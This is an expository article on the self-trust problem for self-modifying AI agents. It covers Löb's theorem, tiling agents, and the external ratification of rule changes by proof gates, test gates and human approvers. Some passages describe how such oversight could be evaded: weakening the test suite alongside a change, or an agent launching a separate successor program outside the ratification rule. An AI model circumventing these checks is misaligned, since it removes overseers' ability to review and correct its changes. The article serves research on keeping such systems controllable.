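# Self-modifying agents and the self-trust problem: can outside ratification of rule changes avoid it?

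## Agents that change their own rules, and what it means to ratify a change

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues a goal and can change its own program as one of its actions. It might replace its planning routine, alter how it weighs evidence, or write a new program to pursue the goal in its place. A different program will then make the decisions, so the agent needs a reason, before it acts, to expect those decisions to serve the goal. The natural reason would be that the new program reasons much as the old one does, and that the old one reasons soundly. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent reasoner of ordinary strength cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound. The self-trust problem is an agent's difficulty in justifying general reliance on its own kind of reasoning, whether in itself or in a program it creates.

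Some researchers look for agent designs that can trust themselves despite the theorem. Much of that work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In another approach, a change to the agent's rules takes effect only if something outside the agent accepts it. Engineers already run systems of this kind. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent, built on a large language model, that revised itself while in live use. For two and a half weeks a human had to approve every change the agent proposed, and for the next five weeks the system relied on automatic checks alone.

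### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

For a program, changing itself is not very different from building another program. An agent's code is data on a machine, so an agent that can write files can overwrite its own code or put new code next to it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent's future self is also part of its environment, and its present actions can shape that future self well or badly. They therefore see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time.

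In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) formalise this idea. They treat an agent's policy as a table that pairs each possible observation with an action. A self-modifying action is an ordinary action with an attached list of the table entries it overwrites. In one example, they compare a robot that uses a soldering iron to change its own circuits with one that only mimes the soldering and from then on behaves exactly as the rewired robot would. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the two robots do equally well, and choosing to self-modify is equivalent to choosing a pattern of future behaviour.

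A *successor* is the agent that results when an agent rewrites itself or builds another agent to pursue its goal. The two cases differ in two ways. An agent that builds another from scratch has to get its goal into the new one, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call value loading. An agent that edits a single routine faces this problem less directly. A builder also continues to exist alongside the agent it built, while after a rewrite only the new version remains, unless someone kept a copy of the old one.

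Ordinary learning is harder to classify, since every program that takes in information changes its memory. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI announced a paper on self-modification in a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, and readers argued in the comments about where self-modification begins. One observed that Tetris changes the blocks on the screen but not its rules. Another answered that a computer with fixed rules can run, as data, a second program whose rules do change. This matters when rule changes need approval and memory changes do not, because a new rule stored as memory would not need approval.

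Suppose an agent runs a warehouse with a fleet of robots. Its goal has two clauses: every order leaves on the evening truck, and no robot enters an aisle while a person is in it. Its old planner compares all routes up to a fixed length and picks one that meets both clauses. The agent has written a new planner, which searches faster and finds plans the old planner would never reach. The agent aims to replace the old planner with the new one.

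### Tiling

A design *tiles* if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation. Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* takes the term from tiles that repeat across a plane. Not every sensible design tiles, even though an agent that works well is an obvious model for its successor. A quantilizer, for example, picks its action at random from the best one percent, say, of a range of actions that its designers trust, to avoid optimizing too hard for a flawed measure of success. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this restraint when it improves itself or builds another agent.

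Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that an earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer to modify the later stage when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier stages trust later ones. This definition is relative to a stated range of possible modifications. It applies to sets of properties because a desirable property seldom tiles alone. For example, if the warehouse agent keeps its robots away from people because it predicts accidents well, it will stay cautious only as long as it keeps predicting them well.

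Most of the theory began in an older setting, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff laid out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, the MIRI paper behind the 2013 post. An agent, A1, acts first. It can either build a second agent, A0, which has the same goal G and acts afterwards, or refrain, which leaves a harmless default outcome. G is a condition that the world either meets or fails to meet. Each agent takes an action only after proving that the action leads to G. Explaining what A1 must prove before it builds A0 requires a little logic.

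### Proofs and provability

A formal theory consists of an exact language, a set of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Finding a proof can take ingenuity, but a simple program can check one line by line.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for all numbers. PA matters here because logicians can code statements, programs and proofs as numbers. A claim such as "this program never outputs 7" or "a proof of P exists" then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able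 to prove. PA can therefore prove things about proofs, including its own.

"T ⊢ P" means that the theory T proves the statement P, and is a claim about T made from outside it. "□P" is a statement in the language of arithmetic that expresses "P is provable in T", so it can appear as a line in T's own proofs. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

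A1 performs an action b only if T ⊢ (b → G), where "→" means "if ... then". A0 follows the same rule. Suppose A1 considers building A0. By inspecting A0's code, A1 can prove that A0 will do b only after finding a proof that b leads to G. A1 therefore knows that if A0 does b, then □(b → G), meaning that T proves b → G. To approve A0, A1 needs to get from □(b → G) to b → G itself. A1 takes that step in practice every time it acts on a proof, but here it would have to prove the step in advance, for whatever A0 might do. If it cannot, it declines to build an agent that reasons exactly as it does, and the design fails to tile.

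Few people expect real agents to act only on proofs, and Yudkowsky's post concedes that formal logic fits most real environments poorly. He defends the exercise by comparing it to chess, where someone who could not describe a perfect player even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a practical one. A commenter objected that so many models of future AI are possible that work on any single one will probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a definite formalism lets people state exactly what it fails to do. That modest claim seems right for the logical setting, which isolates a gap between proof and truth. Whether the gap reappears in other kinds of agents needs separate argument.

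### The Vingean principle

A1 might try to close the gap by working out beforehand everything A0 will do and proving, action by action, that each leads to G. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why this misses the problem. A parent that could check its successor's behaviour in every scenario would already know what the successor would do, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded from this that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular thoughts and actions. They called this the *Vingean principle*, after the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge.

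The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves. But as Yudkowsky describes in *Vingean reflection*, they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and could conclude from this that it would try to win and would go about it effectively. Their confidence was justified, although it was abstract. Demski and Garrabrant give the more everyday example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a future self.

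Under this principle, A1 may reason about A0's actions only in general statements, such as "for every action b, if A0 does b, then G", and may not rely on a list of what A0 will do. The warehouse agent is in the same position. The purpose of the swap is to find plans that the agent cannot find now, so it cannot approve the new planner by reading through those plans. It has to base its approval on how the new planner works. To illustrate the difference in difficulty, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that present methods might verify that a drone keeps to its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that must run a whole war would be harder.

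### External ratification

Under *external ratification*, a rule change takes effect only if something outside the agent's own decision procedure, called the *ratifier*, accepts it. The ratifier may run on the same computer as the agent, but it is external because the agent's reasoning does not produce the verdict. A1 requires proofs, but it does not use external ratification because it finds the proofs and acts on them itself.

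*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) defines a proposed update mathematically as a transformation of the agent's program. One procedure generates proposals, and a second, the gate, must always finish and return a decision. The gate can ratify a harmful change, a *false acceptance*, or refuse a good one, a *false rejection*. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) assigns a probability to each error and tracks both over a long sequence of proposals. Neither probability means much alone, since a gate that refuses everything never makes a false acceptance but also ends all improvement.

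A *proof gate* accepts a change when a checker has verified a proof about it. The warehouse agent might submit the new planner with a proof that every plan it produces keeps robots out of occupied aisles. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a working proof gate, though its agent wrote proofs about other software and did not modify itself. The verification tool Verus checked the agent's proofs for two cryptographic libraries, and further gates rejected any attempt to weaken the claim being proved or add to what was taken on trust, so nobody had to trust how the agent had arrived at its proofs.

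A *test gate* accepts a change based on measured performance. It might run the new planner on a thousand recorded days of orders and compare the results with the old planner's. Yudkowsky's 2013 post gives a reason to prefer proofs where a bad change could be catastrophic. Each test leaves some chance of error, and these chances accumulate over repeated changes. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, an agent would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand changes. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, even the thousandth proof adds no risk. Yudkowsky confines the argument to certain kinds of change, made within the highly predictable environment of a computer chip. People in a warehouse are less predictable, and axioms about them may be false.

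The third kind of ratifier is a human, who reads the code, the proof or the test results and approves or rejects the change. Another AI model can also judge a proposal, and designers can combine different kinds of ratifier. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) proposes that a change may skip human sign-off only if the system keeps an exactly restorable copy of the old version and the automatic verifier's measured strength is above some minimum. If either recoverability or verifier strength is unmeasured, the system refuses the change.

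### What a change alters

The warehouse agent proposes a rule change, which would alter how it picks plans but not what the plans are for. Deleting the clause about people would change the goal. Soares and Fallenstein note that agents have by default an incentive to preserve their preferences. A proposal to change the goal is therefore more likely to come from operators who want to correct a mistake than from the agent. But a rule change can shift the goal without changing its text. Suppose the new planner treats an aisle as empty once the sensors have registered nobody for five seconds. The clause about people would then permit things it used to forbid.

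A change to the ratifier alters what later changes must do to pass. It might add an axiom to the proof checker, drop a hard case from the tests, or give a different person the authority to sign. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) lets the system tighten its own policy unaided but requires a human to merge any change that loosens it. If a proposal combined a new planner with a shorter test suite, a ratifier that checked only the planner's performance would miss the shorter test suite, which is the more consequential change.

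Whether external ratification solves the self-trust problem depends on two questions. The first is whether outside approval removes the need for self-trust, given that the warehouse agent no longer has to prove its new planner sound if a checker or a person makes the decision. The second is whether outside approval still removes that need when agents write successors. The warehouse agent could leave its own code unchanged, write a separate program, start it on another machine and give it the day's orders. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle holds that an agent should judge changes to itself by the same standard as any other action in the world, so it gives the agent no reason to treat writing a successor differently from modifying itself. But a ratification rule that covers only the agent's own code would not cover the new program, which may have its own planner, goal and ratifier.

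## Why a reasoner cannot prove its own reasoning sound

To approve A0, A1 must infer "b leads to G" from "T proves that b leads to G". Mathematicians make this kind of inference whenever they rely on a theorem, because they believe that whatever their theory proves is true. In the language of T, that belief is expressed by T's *soundness schema*, which contains the statement □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for each statement P. An agent that could prove the schema for its own theory could approve a copy of itself with a proof a few lines long.

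Löb's theorem shows that no consistent theory of ordinary strength can prove its own reasoning sound. If such a theory proves □P → P ("if P is provable in this theory, then P") for some statement P, then it already proves P. It can therefore prove the implication only where nobody needs it, because the implication follows trivially from P. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Unless Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the conjecture, it cannot prove that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true.

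The theorem began as the answer to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable in PA" is true but unprovable in PA. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to "this sentence *is* provable in PA", which could apparently be either provable and true or unprovable and false without contradiction. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it is provable. For Henkin's sentence, □P → P holds by construction, and Löb found that this alone is enough to prove P.

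### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about □, which hold for PA and for the stronger theories that mathematicians normally use. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains where each one comes from.

- If T proves P, then T proves □P. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that the object is a proof of P.
- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, anyone can join them and add Q as the last line.
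- T proves □P → □□P. This is the first fact again, now proved inside T. The textbook leaves out the details, which take about a dozen pages.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Here the lemma gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

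The textbook introduces the idea with a mock proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If S is true ..." Suppose S is true. Then what S says holds, and since S is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what S says, so S is true. Therefore Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot express truth for its own sentences. It can express provability, though, and □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) then supplies the missing step from provability to truth.

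Assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → P). L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → P). This is one direction of line 1: given L, a proof of L would yield P.
3. □(L → (□L → P)). Line 2 is provable, because T has just proved it.
4. □L → □(□L → P). If L is provable, so is what follows from it by line 2.
5. □L → (□□L → □P). Distributing □ once more, if L is provable, and provably so, then P is provable.
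6. □L → □□L. If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable.
7. □L → □P. Lines 5 and 6 together show that if L is provable, so is P.
8. □P → P. If P is provable, then P. This is the assumption.
9. □L → P. By lines 7 and 8, if L is provable, then P.
10. L. Line 9 is the very condition to which L is equivalent.
11. □L. L is provable, because T has just proved it.
12. P. Lines 9 and 11 together give P.

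The first seven lines hold for every P, true or false, without assuming that T is sound. Line 8 adds that assumption, and four lines later T has proved P without any direct evidence for P. This argument gives no reason to doubt T. Everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but PA can prove the formal version of that fact only in the trivial cases.

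### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

If P is the contradiction 0 = 1, then □P → P becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, then T proves 0 = 1. A theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

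*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds that a consistency proof of this kind would have been worthless as evidence anyway. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. So whoever builds A1 must have reasons from outside T for trusting T. Löb's theorem does not undermine those reasons, but A1 cannot use them because it acts only on proofs in T.

### Where the theorem blocks A1

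From A0's code, A1 can prove this:

*For every action b, if A0 does b, then T proves that b leads to G.*

To approve A0, it needs this:

*For every action b, if A0 does b, then b leads to G.*

T's soundness schema, applied to statements about actions, would connect the two: for every b, if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G. If T proved this statement, it would prove it for each particular action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove, for each particular action, that the action leads to G. Since A1 acts on whatever T proves to lead to G, A1 would be permitted to take any action, including sending every robot into an aisle full of people. Any T fit to run a warehouse therefore fails to prove the statement, and A1 cannot approve A0 by this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. It is the form the self-trust problem takes for agents that act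 only on proofs.

A1 has no such trouble with a proof it can check. If A0 has already worked out tonight's plan and hands over its proof, A1 can check each line and so prove for itself that the plan leads to G, without assuming that A0 or T is reliable. But when A1 decides whether to build A0, most of A0's proofs do not exist yet, so A1 cannot check them. It knows only that A0 will have a proof for each action, and from that it cannot conclude that the action leads to G.

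*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, shows how odd this is with a machine M that builds an assistant M′ to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. M′ reports that it has proved a statement on which M is waiting to act. M knows exactly how M′ reasons and knows that the proof would pass a check, but it still has to fetch the proof and check every line before it can act. M can do this because the proof already exists. A1 could avoid the problem in the same way if it stayed on and checked each of A0's proofs before A0 acted, but A0 would then be an adviser to A1. An agent that overwrites itself can't do this because it no longer exists to check its successor's proofs.

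The obstacle also arises for agents that weigh uncertain outcomes. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that ranks actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The agent has a default policy and a component called the suggester, which tries to improve on the default. The suggester may propose any action if it attaches a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. If the agent checks the proof and it fails, the agent follows the default.

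People who believe that T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. To justify rewriting itself as another agent of the same design, the agent would have to repeat their argument inside T, including the premise that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T could prove that premise only if it already proved that every action is at least as good as the new default, in which case the new default would be the worst possible policy. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify even obviously correct rewrites in this way.

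The diagonal lemma lets us extend T to a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but by Gödel's second theorem that theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show what could go wrong with an agent that trusted itself this freely. The agent's goal is that someone press a certain button at some time. At each step it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it concludes that waiting is acceptable. Since every later step is identical, the agent never presses the button. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete this argument, because of the same gap that keeps it from approving a good successor, and so it presses the button.

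### Successors that reason in weaker theories

A theory can safely include the soundness schema of a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with T's soundness schema added as axioms, in a form that covers general statements: for every number n, if T proves P(n), then P(n). If T is sound, these axioms are true, so T+1 is sound too. T+2 adds the soundness schema of T+1, and T+3 adds that of T+2.

Suppose an agent reasons in T+3 and considers building a successor that acts only on proofs in T+2. From the successor's code, the agent proves that whenever the successor does b, T+2 proves that b leads to G. An axiom of T+3 then lets the agent infer that b does lead to G, so it can approve the successor without knowing what the successor will do. By the same argument, the successor in T+2 can approve one in T+1, which can approve one in T. The agent in T has no axioms stating that what T or any stronger theory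 proves is true, so it can act but cannot approve an agent that reasons as it does. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC and can rewrite itself in this way only seven times.

A line of agents that starts with infinitely many levels still runs out of them. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω+1, and eventually ω+ω and beyond. The theory T+ω combines T+1, T+2 and all the other finite levels. An agent that reasons in T+ω can trust a successor at any finite level, but not one in T+ω itself. It has to pick some finite level n for its successor, and from there only n more generations are possible. A line that starts at ω+ω can pass through only finitely many levels above ω before it faces the same choice. The ordinals are defined so that every descending sequence of them is finite, so every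 such line of agents ends.

Moving up to stronger theories is easier for someone who trusts the starting theory from outside. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a person who accepts ZFC and is therefore willing to add the statement that ZFC is consistent. The same confidence justifies adding the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on through infinitely many stages. The agents have to move down to weaker theories, because each one must prove its successor's theory sound from inside its own.

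Each step down also reduces mathematical strength, as Goodstein sequences show. A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach zero has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

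For any one starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches zero, because a finite calculation shows this. PA can even prove that, for every n, there is a PA proof that the sequence from n reaches zero. But PA cannot infer from this that, for every n, the sequence from n reaches zero. PA+1 can, because its extra axioms allow this step. If an agent reasoning in PA+1 builds a successor that reasons in PA, the agent knows a theorem that the successor can never prove.

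Few warehouse plans will depend on Goodstein sequences, but some might depend on whether a program finishes on every input, and stronger theories can prove this for more programs. An agent usually builds a successor to get a better reasoner, so a method that guarantees a weaker one defeats the purpose, even if the weakness seldom shows. Other constructions try to keep successors from getting weaker, but they require compromises in what the agents believe.

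### Four things an agent should be able to do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper sets out four desiderata for an agent that reasons about itself and its successors. One is *indefinitely tiling trust*, which would let an agent approve a successor that can approve another, and so on without limit. The descending chain lacks it. Another is *naturalistic trust*, which would let an agent rely on other reasoners in its environment when it knows they reason as it does. M lacks this when it has to recheck the work of M′. A third is *reflective trust*, which would let an agent rely on itself in the same way. Weaver's example is a machine that has a short proof that a certain statement is provable and a procedure for writing out the proof, but the proof itself is astronomically long. The machine knows that it could prove the statement in principle, but it cannot act on that knowledge.

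The remaining desideratum, *coherent quantified belief*, is that an agent that believes it would accept P(n) for each number n should also accept "for every n, P(n)". PA's treatment of Goodstein sequences violates this. The desideratum goes back to a puzzle Weaver posed in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005). Weaver was arguing against the claim that mathematicians of a certain school can justify each of an endless series of larger and larger ordinals but cannot justify the series as a whole. Suppose we could show that a rational actor who has adopted some view of the foundations of mathematics would accept every statement in a set S. The actor should be able to see this too, and could then go beyond S, for instance by asserting that S is consistent, so S was not everything the actor would accept.

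Weaver considers several replies. The actor might not be able to recognise S as a legitimate set, for example if S is infinite and the actor rejects infinite sets. The actor's language might be unable to express the consistency of S. Some special limitation in the actor's beliefs might prevent it from grasping the validity of all of S at once. Or the actor might see that each statement in S has an acceptable proof and still be unable to go on to accept them all. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would prevent this last step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff quote a shortened version of the passage, which hides that this is only one of several replies. The last reply does fit their agents, though, because Löb's theorem gives an agent that reasons in PA just such a set of beliefs.

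In his 2013 reply, Weaver proved that no consistent theory T that includes PA and has a mechanically listable set of axioms can satisfy coherent quantified belief. Let P(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can reason about any number n as follows. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves P(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). T therefore proves that, for every n, T proves P(n). Coherent quantified belief would then require T to prove "for every n, P(n)", which states T's own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this. Giving an agent coherent quantified belief therefore requires changing more than its axioms.

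One option is to change the rule for action. Weaver observes that naturalistic and reflective trust both become easy if a proof that P is provable licenses any action that P licenses. M can then act on the report from M′ without inferring that the reported statement is true. This shows that part of the difficulty comes from requiring a direct proof of success before every action. But the new rule does not cover a proof of the mixed statement "P, or P is provable". Either half would license the action, yet M may be unable to prove either half separately. The agents that Fallenstein and Soares describe constantly produce such statements, since each either has a proof that its action is at least as good as the default or takes the default.

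Deleting every reference to provability before deciding whether to act would be worse. PA can prove that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Deleting the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's own proposal replaces provability with a notion he calls assertibility, and *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) develops it further.

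### How far the obstacle reaches

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can justify by proofs in its own theory, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that this Löbian obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI. A programmer can still write a self-modifying agent that relies on test results, or one with a fixed instruction to trust its successors. Whether an agent can do without such a proof depends on how much harm a bad successor could do and on what other grounds for confidence there are.

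Fallenstein and Soares study agents that reason by formal logic, although they do not consider such agents realistic. They argue that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving agent would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. They also expect similar problems without formal proofs. For example, a system by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues uses probabilities to try to get around the obstacle, but they note that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Christiano doubts that the self-trust problem matters much for safety.

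## Attempts to restore self-trust within logic

The chains of agents in the previous section ended because each step led to a weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper includes two constructions in which the chain never ends. In Herreshoff's, every successor uses a new theory, but none is weaker than PA. In Benja Fallenstein's, every successor uses the same theory as its parent. In both, every agent can prove that its successor is acceptable, but it needs some strange beliefs to do so.

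### Infinitely descending theories

Herreshoff's construction uses an endless sequence of theories, T-0, T-1, T-2 and so on, each of which contains PA. The simplest plan would be to give each theory the soundness schema of the next, but Löb's theorem makes all such theories inconsistent. Herreshoff therefore attached a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory without the axiom of choice. T-n consists of PA and the following axiom for each property φ of numbers:

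*If ψ(n), then for every x, if T-(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

For any particular n, a finite calculation can settle whether ψ(n) holds by decoding n and checking whether it is a proof that ends in a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, ψ(n) holds for every n, and PA can prove each case separately. T-n can therefore prove ψ(n), which gives it the whole soundness schema of T-(n+1). An agent that reasons in T-0 can approve a successor in T-1, which can approve one in T-2, and so on without limit.

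The argument that T-0 is consistent is carried out in ZF and starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number N encodes a contradiction in ZF, so ψ(N) is false. The added axioms of T-N all begin "if ψ(N)", so they are trivially true, and T-N proves only truths about numbers. The added axioms of T-(N−1) amount at most to the claim that T-N proves only truths, which is correct, so T-(N−1) also proves only truths. After N such steps the argument reaches T-0, which must therefore be consistent.

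This argument shows that ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T-0 is consistent". If T-0 were inconsistent, ZF could prove that by checking the contradiction, and so could prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T-0 is consistent too.

However, T-0 is not sound. Let C be the claim that every theory in the sequence proves "ψ fails for some number". Suppose PA proves C. Each T-n contains PA, so it proves that T-(n+1) proves that ψ fails for some number. If ψ(n) holds, the added axioms of T-n then imply that ψ fails for some number. If ψ(n) does not hold, ψ fails for n itself. Either way, T-n proves that ψ fails for some number, and since n could be any number, C follows. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves "if PA proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and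 since PA is sound, C is true.

An agent that reasons in T-0 therefore believes that ZF is inconsistent, although it can prove of each number that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. This is worse than PA's failure to satisfy coherent quantified belief, because PA only fails to accept some general statements whose instances it can prove, while T-0 disproves a true one.

For some goals the false belief does no harm. If T-0 proves that every number has a property that a calculation can check for each number, then every number does have it, because T-0 would also prove any exception by calculation, which would make it inconsistent. "No robot ever enters an occupied aisle" has this form if the agent models the warehouse as a program that it can run one step at a time. But T-0 is unreliable about claims that something will eventually happen.

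### The procrastination paradox

The button agent from the previous section, which forever delays pressing a button, shows what this unreliability can lead to. Suppose the agent at step n reasons in T-n and presses the button unless it can prove that waiting will also lead to a press. The agent in T-0 knows that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in T-1 that someone will press it later. Because T-0 includes the soundness schema of T-1, the agent concludes that someone will press the button in either case, so it waits. The agent in T-1 reasons in the same way about T-2, and so on. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a valid proof from its axioms that somebody will. Every agent expects ψ to fail at some step, where the agent would have no reason to trust the next one and would press the button, but no such step exists.

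Fallenstein and Soares warn that any way around the Löbian obstacle must avoid reintroducing the procrastination paradox, since the obstacle is what makes an agent that reasons in ZFC press the button. They point out that the informal argument assumes very little about how the agent works beyond enough trust in its successor's reasoning.

One solution is for the agent to trust its successor about fewer kinds of statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe a later result of Fallenstein's, an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory proves that the next one is right about statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds at t", where a calculation can settle each case. One such statement is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". An agent can use these theories to justify rewriting itself without limit. "Someone presses the button at some time"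 does not have the required form, so the argument for waiting fails.

The restriction is milder than it looks. Suppose an agent wants to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less so that the total is finite, and it needs to prove that a new plan is at least as good as its default. For any two dates, it can compare the new plan's reward up to the first date, plus the most that could still come afterwards, with the default's reward up to the second date. If the new plan were worse overall, the first quantity would be smaller than the second for some pair of dates. "The new plan is at least as good" is therefore equivalent to the claim that the first quantity is at least as large as the second for every pair of dates, and if the rewards are computable, a calculation can settle each pair.

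### Parametric polymorphism

In Fallenstein's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, an agent proves that an action is safe for κ steps instead of for ever. κ (the Greek letter kappa) is a number that the theory names but never specifies, and one proof works for any value of it. The term comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on data of any type. In the warehouse, a step might be a day, and an action would be safe for κ steps if both clauses of the goal held on each of the next κ days.

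The agent's theory T consists of PA, some facts about the environment and the following axiom for each statement φ(κ), in a form that also covers general statements about actions:

*If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

Suppose A1 considers building A0, an exact copy that will take over after one step. A1 knows that A0 will act only if T proves that the action is safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, A1 has nothing to prove, because every action is safe for zero steps. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that whatever A0 does will be safe for κ − 1 steps. A1 can check directly that the step in which it builds A0 is safe. One safe step followed by κ − 1 more makes κ safe steps, so A1 has proved, without knowing what A0 will do, that building A0 passes the test it applies to every action. A0 has the same theory and test, so it can approve a copy of itself in the same way, and the design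 tiles.

Induction on κ shows that T is sound, meaning that its theorems are true whatever number κ is. When κ is 0, the added axioms are trivially true because they all begin "if κ > 0", so every theorem of T is true. Now suppose that every theorem of T is true when κ is some number k, and let κ be k + 1. The added axioms then amount to "if T proves φ(κ), then φ(k)", which is correct by that supposition. So the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are true when κ is k + 1.

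If T proves that an action is safe for κ steps, then the action is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever. Anyone who accepts the induction can see this, but T cannot prove it in general. T's soundness also protects these agents from the procrastination paradox, because no agent can prove that waiting leads to the button being pressed when it doesn't. An attempted proof fails at κ = 0, where the axiom gives the agent no reason to trust its next self.

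It is hard to make sense of κ as something an agent believes in. The agent accepts a proof of safety for κ steps, but it cannot prove that κ is above 0. If κ is 0, the proof guarantees nothing. Adding κ > 0 to T's axioms would make T inconsistent by Löb's theorem, because T would then have its own soundness schema for statements that do not mention κ. It is also odd that A0 treats its proofs as good for κ steps while A1 treats the same proofs as good for κ − 1. If κ were a fact about the world, such as the number of days until the warehouse closes, it would fall by one each day, but in this construction every generation starts again with the same unknown number.

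Weaver calls both 2013 constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. In logic, a nonstandard number obeys the axioms of arithmetic but is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. T-0 would be right about ZF if such a number could encode the contradiction.

### Weaver's assertibility logic

Weaver's own proposal starts from assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in a particular formal system. Anyone who accepts P may infer that P is assertible. The logic has no general axiom for inferring P from "P is assertible", because adopting one would mean accepting every justification as sound at once, including justifications that rely on the axiom itself. The logic also does not assume that every statement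 about assertibility is either true or false.

These restrictions allow the logic to handle sentences that would otherwise be paradoxical. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible", and suppose that L holds. Then L is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. A paradox would follow if we could also infer that L is assertible because it is false, and true because it is assertible, but the logic does not permit these steps.

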